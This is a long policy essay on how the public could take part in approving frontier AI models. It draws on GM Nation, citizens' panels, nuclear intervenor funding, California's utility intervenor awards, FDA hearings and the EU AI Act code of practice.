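In March 2004, Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, told Parliament that she opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape that the government had tested on farms, but agreed in principle to GM maize under conditions (Hansard, 2004). She based both decisions on field trials that had measured the crops' effects on wildlife. When Whittingdale asked what the debate had been for, she replied that it was meant to explore public concerns and was not intended as a referendum.

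Three weeks later Bayer CropScience, the only company with permission to grow the maize, dropped its plans, saying the government's conditions made the crop uneconomic (Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004)). The public got the delay that the closed groups had wanted, but probably not because of the debate, whose influence on policy Rowe and colleagues judged to be minor.

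### Panels on AI

Governments and researchers have already consulted large numbers of people about AI. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes a collection of case studies on more than 80 such exercises over five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. The collection supports the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign launched in Geneva in July 2026 during the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

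The campaign wants local community assemblies and international panels to contribute to the UN talks and the AI summit that Switzerland will host in 2027. Its main proposal, which Davies outlines in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, is that officials create "docking points", fixed places in their procedures where they hear and consider panels' conclusions. The proposal responds to a gap in outside groups' influence. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) found that these groups had won more access to successive AI summits but still had little influence over agendas and outcomes.

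So far the Citizens' Track has mainly been preparing the assemblies. In September its organisers planned workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for the assemblies (Citizens' Track on AI). It is also aimed at international talks, which do not approve or block any AI system. Even if a panel's report reached the UN, a national regulator would still need to act on it.

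Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, proposes a panel with more direct power. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), he suggests that 100 randomly chosen Americans serve two-year terms on a council that would pick three AI constitutions, documents in which developers set out the values and rules a model should follow. The federal government would then buy only models trained on one of the three.

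Council members would first spend three months learning about AI. Candidate constitutions could come from developers, research organisations, or members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI, the government's AI testing office, would check the candidates for missing components and undue risks, and test how models trained on each one behaved. CAISI could recall the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. Developers could ignore the council and give up federal contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks companies and non-profits would come to prefer the approved models as well.

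The council would make a decision with consequences, which GM Nation's participants never did, but it could only choose among documents that others had written. The public could add a document to the list by collecting 100,000 signatures. Only an organised group is likely to manage that, so this route would favour the groups that a lottery is supposed to bypass. Experts from government and industry would write the training materials, and Frazier does not reserve a role for critics of the industry. A Danish-style oversight committee could fix that.

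Frazier's council would also have no say in the approval of models. A developer could release a model with advanced hacking abilities to everyone except federal agencies even if the council objected. Panels may be too slow to review individual models, since a Danish conference took six months and the current American framework allows 30 days. They could be more useful when a regulator writes general rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a panel could advise on how verifiers should weigh a model's expected benefits against a small chance of catastrophe, and its advice would apply to every model the verifiers assessed.

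### Participation without power

Critics have long argued that public participation can make a decision look legitimate without giving participants any control over it. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation in federal housing programmes, set out the classic version of this argument in 1969, using a "ladder" with eight rungs. On the bottom two, officials manipulate participants or treat their objections as something to cure. The next three are informing, consulting and placating, which Arnstein called tokenism because officials can listen and then do as they like. Participants share in the decision only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) applies the ladder to AI and concludes that users usually reach the informing or consultation rungs at best.

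Mona Sloane and three co-authors took this criticism further in *Participation is not a design fix for machine learning*, warning of "participation-washing", in which organisations use community involvement to improve their image. They argued that it can also exploit the people who give their time and knowledge. On this view, a weak panel may be worse than none, because opponents of a decision then have to explain why they reject something the public supposedly helped to make.

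GM Nation is a good example for the critics. It belongs on Arnstein's consultation rung, and many participants suspected it would change little. Some observers thought the government had already made up its mind. Michael Meacher, environment minister until 2003, told the Open University that the exercise was "cheese-paring" because ministers did not want too many people involved. The Danish conferences were also only advisory, so Arnstein would not have placed them much higher. But their panels wrote their own questions and reported to the people who would vote, and at least one vote went against funding a technology. An advisory panel can therefore matter if it reports before officials have decided.

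Panels that AI companies pay for raise a further problem. In 2023 OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants for experiments in setting rules for AI democratically, and Meta published the results of a deliberation on bullying and harassment that it had run with Stanford University. Both companies described this work as a complement to regulation. A commentary on the website Democracy Technologies, *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes*, objects that a company should not commission the public's verdict on its own industry, because it chooses the questions even if it never interferes with the discussion. OpenAI's suggested topics left out several on which it faced the most criticism, including copyright in training data and the resources its systems use. Cohen and Suzor doubt company consultations for much the same reason. The commentary is more sympathetic to companies that consult people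 about their internal practices, where the company does make the decisions.

### A duty to respond, and public money

Supporters of panels answer the first criticism by asking for a binding duty to respond. Before a panel meets, the authority would commit to replying publicly to every recommendation by a fixed date, with reasons for each one it rejected. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking region accepted a similar duty in 2019, when it set up a permanent citizens' council. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) call for the UN talks to have a formal route for outside evidence and a regular reporting cycle.

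An authority with a duty to respond can still reject a panel's recommendations, just as a regulator can answer a public comment and change nothing. The duty mainly makes a refusal more visible and gives outside groups something specific to criticise. It also depends on the panel making specific recommendations. Beckett responded to GM Nation by summarising its findings and thanking those who took part. She could avoid explaining why maize should go ahead when even the closed groups had wanted delay, because the organisers had asked participants to discuss GM crops and not to recommend a decision.

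To address the worry about company money, a parliament or government should commission and fund the panel. Paying each member of Frazier's council $25,000 a year would cost $2.5 million, which a levy like Pennsylvania's could raise from a single large developer. Staff and expert witnesses would add to this. As long as the government ran the panel, a levy would keep the cost off taxpayers without letting any developer choose the questions.

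Public funding removes the company's conflict of interest but leaves panels dependent on politicians. GM Nation had a budget of only £500,000, and its organisers struggled to get that much. The Danish government dissolved the Board of Technology in 2011, after more than 20 conferences, although a successor organisation took up its work. Germany's federal government closed its citizen participation unit in 2025. In February 2026 the canton of Geneva cancelled a citizens' assembly on local democracy shortly before it was due to start, although a thousand people had registered (Swissinfo's *Are citizens' assemblies on the decline in an era of eroding democracy?*). The parliamentary majority complained that the assembly lacked a specific mandate and transparent funding. A law that fixed a panel's question, its budget and the date of the authority's reply would address both complaints, though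 a later parliament could still repeal it.

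## The case for expert review without public parties

Supporters of expert review would leave out funded intervenors, official advocates and citizens' panels, and have only the regulator's specialists test the model, question the developer and decide. The public would make its choices earlier, through Congress and perhaps through the general rules that the specialists apply. Some supporters want to spare developers a slow and costly process. Others worry more about dangerous models, and fear that hearings would keep the regulator from stopping one in time.

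### Technical work at speed

An evaluator might spend a week trying to get a model to break into a copy of a hospital's network. Whether the attempt succeeded is a question of fact that most members of the public could do little to help answer. Evaluators make mistakes, but supporters of expert review think better evaluators would correct more of them than a public hearing would.

The pace of releases also counts against hearings. On November 18, 2026, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Giving each model the full 30 days that the current American framework allows would have required 120 days of review, so a regulator would have had two or three reviews of this one developer under way at any time. An intervenor would have had to find an expert, study the tests and file evidence on a new model about every 12 days.

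A count of named releases understates how often models change. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy writer Ball (2025) noted that developers already updated their models almost weekly. Ball doubts that a central regulator could keep up, and proposes that private bodies authorised by the government certify developers who opt in. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Someone harmed by that misuse would lose a claim against the developer despite having had no part in the certification.

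The speed argument is weaker if the regulator reviews companies instead of models. Ball also recommends this, because a company lasts longer than any definition of a frontier model. A yearly review of how a company tests, secures and releases its models would also give outsiders time to hire an expert and prepare a case. The regulator could then keep quick, closed reviews for the few releases that add a dangerous new ability.

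Supporters also argue that test results can help attackers. A full report might list the prompts that got past a model's safeguards, or describe unrepaired software flaws that the model found. Regulators have good reason to withhold those details, but outsiders can make some arguments without them. For example, the rural patients' association in the invented case wants to show how slowly small hospitals install updates, and it needs only a rough idea of what the model can do. Regulators can also show sensitive evidence to selected outsiders.

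### What the law owes a developer

The developer's claim to a prompt decision has a basis in American constitutional law. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how courts would treat a law requiring a licence to train or release a model. Both work for organisations concerned with AI safety and want such a law to survive a lawsuit. They expect a court to treat at least some AI development or output as protected speech, although the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

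A licence that a developer needs before it can speak is an administrative prior restraint. Courts normally accept one only if the law sets clear standards, requires a prompt decision, allows an appeal to a court and makes the government justify a refusal. These safeguards are unnecessary if the law regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, whatever its content.

A developer would also have a right to fair procedure before the government took away its licence. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law that suspended an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. Mark and Scher think a developer could demand a hearing on the same grounds, except in an emergency. For example, courts have let officials seize diseased food before hearing from the owner.

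An outsider who fears a model's effects on the general public usually has no entitlement comparable to the developer's. The Constitution therefore gives the developer a stronger claim to a quick answer than it gives the outsider to a hearing. But it does not require the government to exclude outsiders. Companies that apply to build power plants have the same right to fair procedure, and they have faced intervenors since the 1960s. A regulator could set a firm deadline for everyone, and outsiders could meet it if they had money and evidence at the start.

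### The proposed exemption from notice and comment

Mark and Scher also want to speed up the writing of the rules that reviewers would apply. They ask Congress to exempt AI licensing from public notice and comment, review by the White House's regulatory office, and the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires an agency to get approval before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions.

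By their account, the White House can take 90 days to review a proposed rule and another 90 to review the final one. Between the two reviews, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, though a complex rule may need 180. An ordinary comment period would bring the total to as much as 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. At Google DeepMind's autumn pace, a developer would release about 20 models in that time. Approval under the paperwork law can take another 208 days of preparation and notices, and Mark and Scher also list a final review of 60 days.

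Agencies can already skip public comment when they have "good cause", or when a rule concerns military or foreign affairs. In 2004 an appeals court upheld a rule that let the government revoke pilots' certificates on security grounds, although officials had issued it without comment more than a year after the September 11 attacks. But a judge later struck down the federal mask mandate on public transport, partly because health officials had misused the good-cause exception. An AI regulator that relied on that exception could lose its rules the same way, so Mark and Scher want Congress to write an exemption from public comment into the statute.

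Their own figures suggest a less drastic change. White House review takes up to 180 of the 240 days, and public comment takes at most 60. Congress could drop the White House review, keep public comment and save up to three-quarters of the time. Comments add more than 60 days in total, because the agency has to answer them, but they help a rule survive in court. Mark and Scher warn that judges strike down rules when an agency has "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", and outsiders can point out such gaps while the agency still has time to fix them. In an emergency, an agency can put a rule into force immediately and take comments afterwards, as many American agencies have done.

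### Bagley's argument against procedure

The best-known argument for giving agencies fewer procedures to follow, legal scholar Nicholas Bagley's *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), is not about AI. Republicans in Congress had proposed making agencies hold hearings with cross-examination before issuing the most important rules, and critics on the left replied that this would stop agencies from protecting people. Bagley begins by asking why, if more procedure prevents good regulation, the same critics do not want to remove some of the existing procedure.

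Lawyers usually defend procedure on the grounds that it makes agencies legitimate and stops them from serving private interests. Bagley thinks procedure serves both goals less directly than lawyers assume, and may undermine them. No set of procedures is neutral. Stricter court review, for example, helps whoever has the most to lose from government action. Bagley would judge an agency's legitimacy by how well it achieves public goals, and notes that Congress and the president can still restrain an agency that has few formal procedures. Writers such as Ezra Klein and Jennifer Pahlka have since taken up the argument, according to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a think tank.

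Kovacs (2019) replied in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law* that Bagley writes about what the law ought to require, while the Administrative Procedure Act determines what agencies must do now. Even if Bagley is right, an AI regulator could not drop public comment on that basis, so the decision again rests with Congress.

Who benefits from extra procedure in an AI review depends on what happens if officials do nothing. Under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market until the government approved it, so extra hearings would help anyone who wanted to block the model, including a rival company. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, developers could release models unless the commerce secretary intervened, so extra hearings before an emergency order would help the developer. A safety group that asked for the same hearing rights under both bills would slow down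 releases under the MONITOR Act and restrictions under the FRONTIER Act. By Bagley's argument, the group therefore has reason to want a hearing before an approval and a fast procedure for an emergency order.

### The ban on paying nuclear intervenors

Congress has previously limited public participation, without abolishing it, by forbidding regulators to pay for it. In 1974 the Senate proposed paying intervenors in nuclear cases, but the final law omitted the provision. In February 1976 the Comptroller General, head of what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could pay intervenors from its existing budget if it needed their participation and they could not afford to take part.

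The commission refused that November to fund intervenors. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *NRC Declines to Fund Indigent Participants in Agency Proceedings* (1977), it doubted that paid intervenors would add much more than unpaid ones, because reactor safety was a well-developed field and its own staff examined applications thoroughly. It expected a funding scheme to delay licences and cost perhaps several million dollars. It also thought Congress, rather than unelected officials, should decide whether to spend the money.

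The commission made one exception. It asked Congress for $200,000 to help participants who could not afford to take part in a rulemaking on plutonium fuel, because the issues were new and the decision would have wide effects. The same reasoning would favour funding participation in the approval of frontier models, which are far less well understood than reactors were in 1976. In March 1979, 28 months after the refusal, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Funded intervenors might not have prevented the accident, but it showed that the commission's staff understood reactor safety less well than the commission had claimed.

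In January 1980 GAO again found that the commission could pay needy intervenors who were likely to contribute substantially. That July the commission tried a cheaper form of help, offering intervenors free copying and free transcripts, which could cost $1,000 a day. Congress then stopped the payments in *Public Law 96-367* (1980), a spending law dated October 1 that forbade the use of its funds "to pay the expenses of, or otherwise compensate, parties intervening" in proceedings it funded.

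Congress gave no reasons in the law. The commission's 1976 statement is the fullest official explanation of why a nuclear regulator should not pay intervenors, but members of Congress may have had other motives.

GAO has read the ban broadly. In December 1980 it ruled that the ban covered the free transcripts as well as cash (GAO, 1980). The commission could still cut the number of copies every party had to file from 20 to 2, since this removed a cost instead of paying it. In 1983 GAO found that the ban overrode a general law that lets people who win certain cases against the government recover their legal costs (*Availability of funds for payment of intervenor attorney fees*). FERC, whose money came from the same annual law as the ban, later tried to use the ban to avoid paying about $44,000 in fees for a court case. An appeals court ordered it to pay in *Electrical District No. 1 v. Federal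 Energy Regulatory Commission* (1987), because the ban covers an agency's own proceedings and not lawsuits.

In 1992 Congress extended the ban on paying intervenors to all later spending laws for energy and water, so nuclear intervenors still pay their own costs. The Commerce Department gets its money from a different spending law, so the ban would not stop a new AI regulator there from paying intervenors. Congress could, however, add a similar ban to that law.

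### No public role

Supporters of expert review disagree about how much to limit public participation. In the most restrictive version, only the regulator and the developer take part. The secret American framework works this way in practice. Mark and Scher's exemptions would also eliminate public comment on the rules, but they would keep the developer's right to an appeal and to clear standards.

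Critics reply that officials can use secret discretion for political ends, for instance by clearing a friendly company's model quickly and delaying a rival's. The developer's right of appeal protects against unfair delay but not undeserved approval, because a company that benefits from such an approval will not complain. Bagley answers that Congress and the president remain as checks, but this is less reassuring when the president's own staff run the review and members of Congress have to write letters to find out how it works.

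Experts also need someone to question the developer's data. Victor Gilinsky, the nuclear commissioner who dissented in 1976, argued that intervenors had often improved the commission's decisions by challenging the position its staff had taken in public. The majority unintentionally gave him some support. According to Environmental Law Reporter, the majority thought intervenors did not need funding in enforcement cases partly because the staff already fully opposed the company. In licensing cases, it relied instead on the staff's expertise.

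A regulator could answer Gilinsky without admitting outsiders by assigning some of its own specialists to argue against release. They would have the necessary clearances and could see all the evidence. This would probably catch more technical errors than a public hearing, but only if the specialists' careers did not depend on the officials they were contradicting. The specialists would still lack the local knowledge of a group like the rural patients' association.

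### A public role in writing the rules

A second group of supporters would let the public help write the rules but not take part in individual reviews. They think value judgements, such as how much risk to accept for faster medical research, belong with elected legislators and in rules that apply to every developer. If reviewers made these judgements in each review, two similar models could get different decisions because different people attended the hearings. The FRONTIER Act's July text comes close to this position, since it would let anyone comment on the regulator's rules.

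Outside groups would also get more for their money from a rulemaking than from separate reviews of each model. The nuclear commission said in 1976 that a rulemaking lets participants concentrate their resources. For example, a group with $60,000 could pay for one serious study of a proposed rule, or spend $3,000 on each of 20 models.

However, a rule leaves much to decide in each case. It might require reviewers to weigh a model's benefits against its risks without specifying how much a 1% chance of a serious attack on hospitals should count. The regulator could write something more exact, such as a maximum score on a particular hacking test. But Mark and Scher expect measures of capability and safety to change within months, so the regulator would have to keep rewriting an exact rule. Public comment on every rewrite would bring back the delays, but without it officials would make the value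 judgements alone. The pace of AI development, used as an argument against public hearings, is therefore also a reason to doubt that rules can settle the public's values in advance.

### Public review after release

Outsiders could also participate after a model is on the market. The developer would get a quick decision, and outsiders could use evidence from real use, which is often better than test evidence. Outsiders would need the right to demand a new review, and the regulator would need the power to withdraw the model. The EU's complaint procedure and the FDA's citizen petitions offer part of this, though neither guarantees a new decision.

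Nuclear regulation shows how Congress might limit which approvals need a hearing first. In a case brought by a citizen, Sholly, an appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to hold a hearing, if anyone asked for one, before it changed a reactor's licence, even if the change posed no significant hazard (Environmental Law Reporter (1981)). Congress then changed the law, and since 1983 the commission has been able to put such a change into effect at once and hold the hearing later. An AI regulator could treat routine model updates the same way and keep hearings before release for models with new and dangerous abilities. Developers would have a strong incentive to call their updates routine, so much would depend on who made that decision.

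Review after release suits models that run on the developer's own computers, because the developer can change them or switch them off, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Fable in June. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards, so a later finding that the model was dangerous would come too late.

### Evidence that would test the argument

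Several claims on each side are about facts, and researchers could test them.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders add little to a technical review | Case records that show who first raised each problem the regulator acted on |
| Participation makes reviews longer | The length of similar reviews with and without intervenors |
| Models appear too fast for outsiders to take part | The number of releases each year that add a significant new ability, leaving out routine updates |
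| Test results help attackers | A trial in which two similar teams of security testers attack the same system, and only one has the test report |
| Rules can settle questions of value in advance | Several reviewers apply the same rule to the same file; if they agree on the facts but reach different decisions, the rule has left the values open |
| Officials use secret reviews for political ends | The length and result of each developer's reviews, compared with its political ties and the risks of its models |

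The trial with security testers would be the easiest to run, and its result would probably depend on the kind of information. A list of successful prompts might help attackers a great deal, but an overall score might barely help them. The test for political bias is the hardest to run while reviews stay secret, because nobody outside the government can compare how it treated different developers. Even the yearly statistics De Mooy has asked for would not be enough unless they named each developer.

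Evidence cannot settle other parts of the disagreement. Even if a study showed that hearings delay a model by two months and prevent one serious mistake in every fifty reviews, people could still disagree about whether the delay was worth it. They could also disagree about whether someone who may be harmed by a model has a right to be heard even when the hearing is unlikely to change the result.

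## Who takes part, and with what money

Supporters of funding think outside groups stay away from reviews because they cannot afford to take part. Supporters of expert review doubt that paying these groups would give the regulator much that it lacks. Both claims depend partly on who takes part now. Researchers have counted participants in American rulemaking, where agencies publish most of the comments they receive, and auditors have traced some of the public money. Companies dominate participation in technical rulemaking, but the imbalance varies widely by subject.

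### Who comments on federal rules

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) studied 90 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic air pollution from industry. Law students coded the agency's index for each rule, which listed letters, meetings and phone calls as well as formal comments. On average, industry sent 81% of the comments on a rule and public interest groups sent 4%. Industry commented on every rule, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half.

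The gap was wider before EPA published a proposal. While drafting a rule, the agency recorded an average of 84 informal contacts with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. It also exchanged about as many letters with companies to obtain data as it had informal contacts with industry. EPA had no legal duty to log contacts at this stage, so the true totals may be higher. Former employees suggested that the logs were not biased towards either side.

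Companies also learned from EPA's requests for data that a rule was coming, but public interest groups received no such requests. Groups that did find out needed staff to respond. One company official described spending about nine months on a 300-page document containing a draft regulation and technical data, which he or she gave to EPA before the agency had really started work. Few campaign groups could assign an engineer for that long to a rule that might get no press coverage.

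Air toxics may be an extreme case. Wagner and colleagues cite an earlier study of 40 rules from four agencies, in which businesses sent 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%. The mix of commenters can be very different for rules that attract more public attention. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) estimated that individuals wrote 71% of the comments on EPA rules between 2010 and 2022. They guessed each commenter's type from the comment's title, and a stricter method cut organisations' share from 29% to 14%.

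Fan and Yao argue that the inequality lies in which parts of a rule each kind of commenter can find and contest. A 200-page proposal can contain hundreds of obligations. A resident might write that a factory should pollute less, while the factory's lawyer asks EPA to measure emissions as a yearly average instead of a daily one. Each counts as one comment, but only the lawyer has proposed a specific change to the rule's text.

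### Who stays away

Counts of comments leave out everyone who did not comment. Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) tried to include them in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, a working draft. They collected 264,709 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation after the banking crisis, and matched the commenters to databases of nearly 500,000 banks, credit unions, listed companies and non-profits. This let them compare organisations that commented with similar ones that did not.

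About 12% of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2% of member-owned credit unions and 0.2% of other non-profits. The last figure overstates the problem, because most non-profits have no particular interest in financial rules. Comparisons within each type are more informative. Credit unions that commented had average assets of $675 million, against $183 million for those that did not. Non-profits that commented had about eleven times the assets of those that did not, but non-profits with more volunteers were no more likely to comment.

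These results fit the idea that a lack of money keeps groups out, although they don't prove it. A richer organisation can pay for a lawyer, but it may also have more to lose from a rule. The comparison between types of bank also suggests that having more to lose matters. Among institutions with about $1 billion in assets, the researchers estimated that a commercial bank had a 29% chance of commenting and a savings association 12%. A grant would help a group that wants to take part but cannot afford to, but it would do less for one that has never considered taking part.

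Wealth also affected who met officials in person. When the Federal Reserve was writing its limits on debit card fees, it met individually with Bank of America, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo, but not with any small bank. The law exempted small banks from the limits, but they feared that the large banks' lower fees would become the market price.

A regulator may hear less about certain subjects if some groups don't take part. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies since 2016 and used AI models to classify the main concern in each. Economic costs were the main concern in 63% of industry comments, and safety in 2%. Safety was the main concern in 39% of comments from labour unions. A regulator that heard only from companies would therefore learn a lot about a rule's costs and little about safety, even if every company told the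 truth.

### Comments on AI policy

Federal agencies have asked for comments on AI many times, and the commenters are more varied than those on air toxics. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 federal proposals and requests for information that mentioned AI and led to some government response. These drew 13,698 comments. Individuals wrote well over half, but most of theirs were under two pages, and the researchers excluded short comments. Businesses wrote 709 (27%) of the remaining 2,664, more than any other group.

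The researchers then extracted the sources each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, and universities cited about eight times as much research as businesses did. This is evidence against the theory that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical material, at least in AI comments. It isn't conclusive, because a company can describe its own tests in detail without citing anything. Tran and colleagues also note that industry has other ways to reach officials, including lobbying and testimony to Congress.

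Every side has regular participants. About 5% of commenters accounted for 55% of all references commenters made to their own work, and they included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities.

A smaller consultation was closer to balanced. In March 2025 a working group on AI policy in California published a draft report and invited experts to respond. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group received over 60 responses, at least a quarter each from industry, academia and civil society. The report made general recommendations and no company's product depended on it, so developers had much less reason to send a team of lawyers than they would in a review of their own models.

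### Who received California's money

California has had a programme for repaying intervenors for decades. The California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013) reports that the commission awarded $25.5 million on 337 claims from 2008 to 2012, or about $5 million a year. Ten groups received 84% of it, and The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group that specialises in these cases, received half.

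| Recipient | Claimed | Awarded | Share of claim paid | Share of all awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Utility Reform Network | $13.4 million | $12.7 million | 94% | 50% |
| Utility Consumers' Action Network | $3.4 million | $3.0 million | 87% | 12% |
| Disability Rights Advocates | $1.6 million | $1.3 million | 83% | 5% |
| Seven other groups in the top ten | $5.7 million | $4.4 million | 77% | 17% |
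| All other recipients | $6.2 million | $4.1 million | 67% | 16% |

The programme supported a variety of interests. The top ten recipients included environmental organisations, a group for low-income and minority customers, and a neighbourhood association that received $461,000 for a single case. The auditors reviewed 15 proceedings and found a broad range of customers represented. They could not tell how many of these groups would have taken part without the money, although it seems unlikely that a group could have spent $12.7 million on utility cases from small donations.

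This concentration suits a programme meant to support experienced opponents of the utilities, but not one meant to bring in people the regulator has never heard from. An AI programme would probably develop the same way unless it reserved some money for new applicants, because the first groups to learn how models work would have an advantage in every later review.

Newcomers may also have more trouble recovering their costs. As the last two columns show, groups outside the top ten recovered 67 cents of each dollar they claimed, while The Utility Reform Network recovered 94. Experienced groups may know better what the commission will accept. A small group that has already spent the money cannot easily absorb losing a third of it.

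Late payment makes this worse. The commission missed its deadline for 94% of claims and made 30% of its awards more than six months late. It had never analysed the causes, and the auditors warned that the delays might discourage some groups. The delays also cost customers money, because late awards earn interest.

California's regulator found it useful to pay outside groups through the programme, even though the state's official advocate was much larger than they were. The advocate had 137 authorised positions and took part in 176 proceedings in 2012. Its acting director told the auditors that outside groups complemented its work by adding expertise or raising issues it had not addressed.

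### The Federal Trade Commission's programme

The best-known federal attempt to pay outside groups was at the Federal Trade Commission. A 1975 law let the commission pay the lawyers and expert witnesses of people who took part in its rulemakings on unfair business practices. An applicant had to represent an interest that would otherwise lack adequate representation, show that its participation was necessary for a fair decision, and be unable to afford the cost of taking part. Total payments could not exceed $1 million a year.

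Congress let businesses apply for the money, but no more than a quarter of each year's payments could go to those the proposed rule would regulate. This let a small shopkeeper get money to contest a rule while keeping industry from taking over the fund. In 1980, during a wider reaction against the commission's consumer rules, Congress capped the amount any one participant could receive, and in 1994 it repealed the commission's power to make the payments.

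In California, a cap of $1 million a year per recipient would have limited The Utility Reform Network to $5 million over the five years, instead of the $12.7 million it received. The cap would have freed money for other groups only if they had applied, and customers might have lost the specialists who knew the utilities best.

### Speakers with ties to the developer

Groups that cannot get public money may accept it from the company whose product is under review. At the FDA's advisory committee meetings, patients often use the public session to describe their illness. Matthew Abola and Vinay Prasad examined all 49 meetings of the cancer drug committee from 2009 to 2014 and analysed the 103 public speakers at 28 of them, according to ecancer's *Uncovering the financial ties of advocates for cancer drug approval*. Nearly a third of these speakers received financial support from the maker of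 the drug under review, according to TechNewsLit (2016).

Prasad said that industry had "hijacked that microphone" and was using it as a second presentation. That may be unfair to some of the speakers. A patient who takes a company's money to travel to Washington may believe every word of the testimony, and few seriously ill people could afford the trip without help. The money still affects which patients the committee hears, because a company has no reason to pay for someone the drug harmed.

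Disclosure only partly solves the problem. A later study, which MDedge describes, looked at 112 speakers at FDA meetings on pain treatments. About 20% disclosed a conflict of interest. Another 5% had an undisclosed earlier tie to the company, and 13% had an undisclosed tie of uncertain date. Of the 112 speakers, 76 supported approval, and those with a conflict were more than eight times as likely to do so when the researchers counted the ties of uncertain date. Companies probably look for people who already like the drug, so this doesn't prove that money changed anyone's opinion.

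An AI regulator that held public hearings without paying anyone's expenses should expect the same pattern. Developers have many satisfied users and could easily bring a teacher or a disabled person who depends on a model to ask for its quick approval. People who lost work to that model, or whose data an attacker stole with its help, would have to pay their own expenses. A modest public travel fund would partly correct this imbalance and would cost much less than funding lawyers and experts.

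### The money around AI policy

The spending gap in AI is already large, even though no formal approval process exists. Meta reported more than $24 million of federal lobbying in 2024, nearly as much as California awarded to all intervenors in the five years the auditors examined. Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, so the comparison shows what one company can afford but little about its AI policy. OpenAI reported $1.76 million that year, up from $260,000 in 2023.

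Election spending is larger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political network that opposes strict state regulation of AI, with commitments of more than $100 million. But in February 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both sums came from the industry, so voters mostly saw a dispute among AI companies and their investors.

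Regulators have far less money. Congress gave CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million for 2024. In 2023, Britain put £100 million into the body that became its AI Security Institute. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, has reported a staff of more than 125. These budgets pay for the regulators' own testing, and little would be left for outside participants unless developers paid for them.

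Private foundations are the main source of money for civil society groups that work on AI. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, announced Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years. That is $100 million a year, about twenty times California's annual awards to intervenors. If a small part of this money paid for evidence in regulatory cases, groups could take part without waiting for a public programme, though foundations choose the causes they support.

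Developers also give grants. OpenAI set up a $50 million fund in 2025 for non-profits and community organisations. Many recipients will never comment on a regulation, and a food bank that uses a grant to run its bookings has done nothing wrong. But if a recipient testified about an OpenAI model, the regulator would need to know about the grant. The FRONTIER Act addresses conflicts of interest among auditors and verifiers but has no similar rule for people who comment. The cancer-drug meetings suggest that it may need one.

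### Who wrote the EU code of practice

The EU invited outsiders to help write the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, other companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, took part in the opening meeting in September 2024. Independent experts chaired the working groups and published several drafts for written comment before the Commission released the final code in July 2025.

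The formal invitation was broad, but participants did not all have the same access. Developers attended separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that other participants had mostly been limited to large online meetings, where they could type questions and vote for the ones they wanted answered. Reporters Without Borders left the process, saying the drafts did too little to protect access to reliable information.

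The Commission had a reason to meet separately with developers, who know how they test their models. A code that no developer could follow would have been useless, especially as signing it is voluntary. EPA officials gave a similar explanation for their early meetings with industry. But in both cases companies got private access because regulators needed technical information, and nothing prevented the companies from using the meetings to argue about how strict the rules should be. Regulators could keep the private meetings and publish minutes, or hold an equal number with other groups.

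*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the code, and that the code leaves developers considerable discretion over how to comply. Large organisations of authors, musicians and publishers took part throughout, but said after the code was published that the drafters had largely ignored their comments on copyright. A list of 1,000 participants would have included these organisations, so the number of participants does not show how much influence they had.

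### Publicly funded bodies in AI standards

Developers of high-risk AI systems can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following technical standards, which private standards organisations write. Companies send most of the experts who do this work, so under a 2012 regulation the EU funds organisations to represent consumers (ANEC), workers (the European Trade Union Confederation), environmental interests (ECOS) and small businesses.

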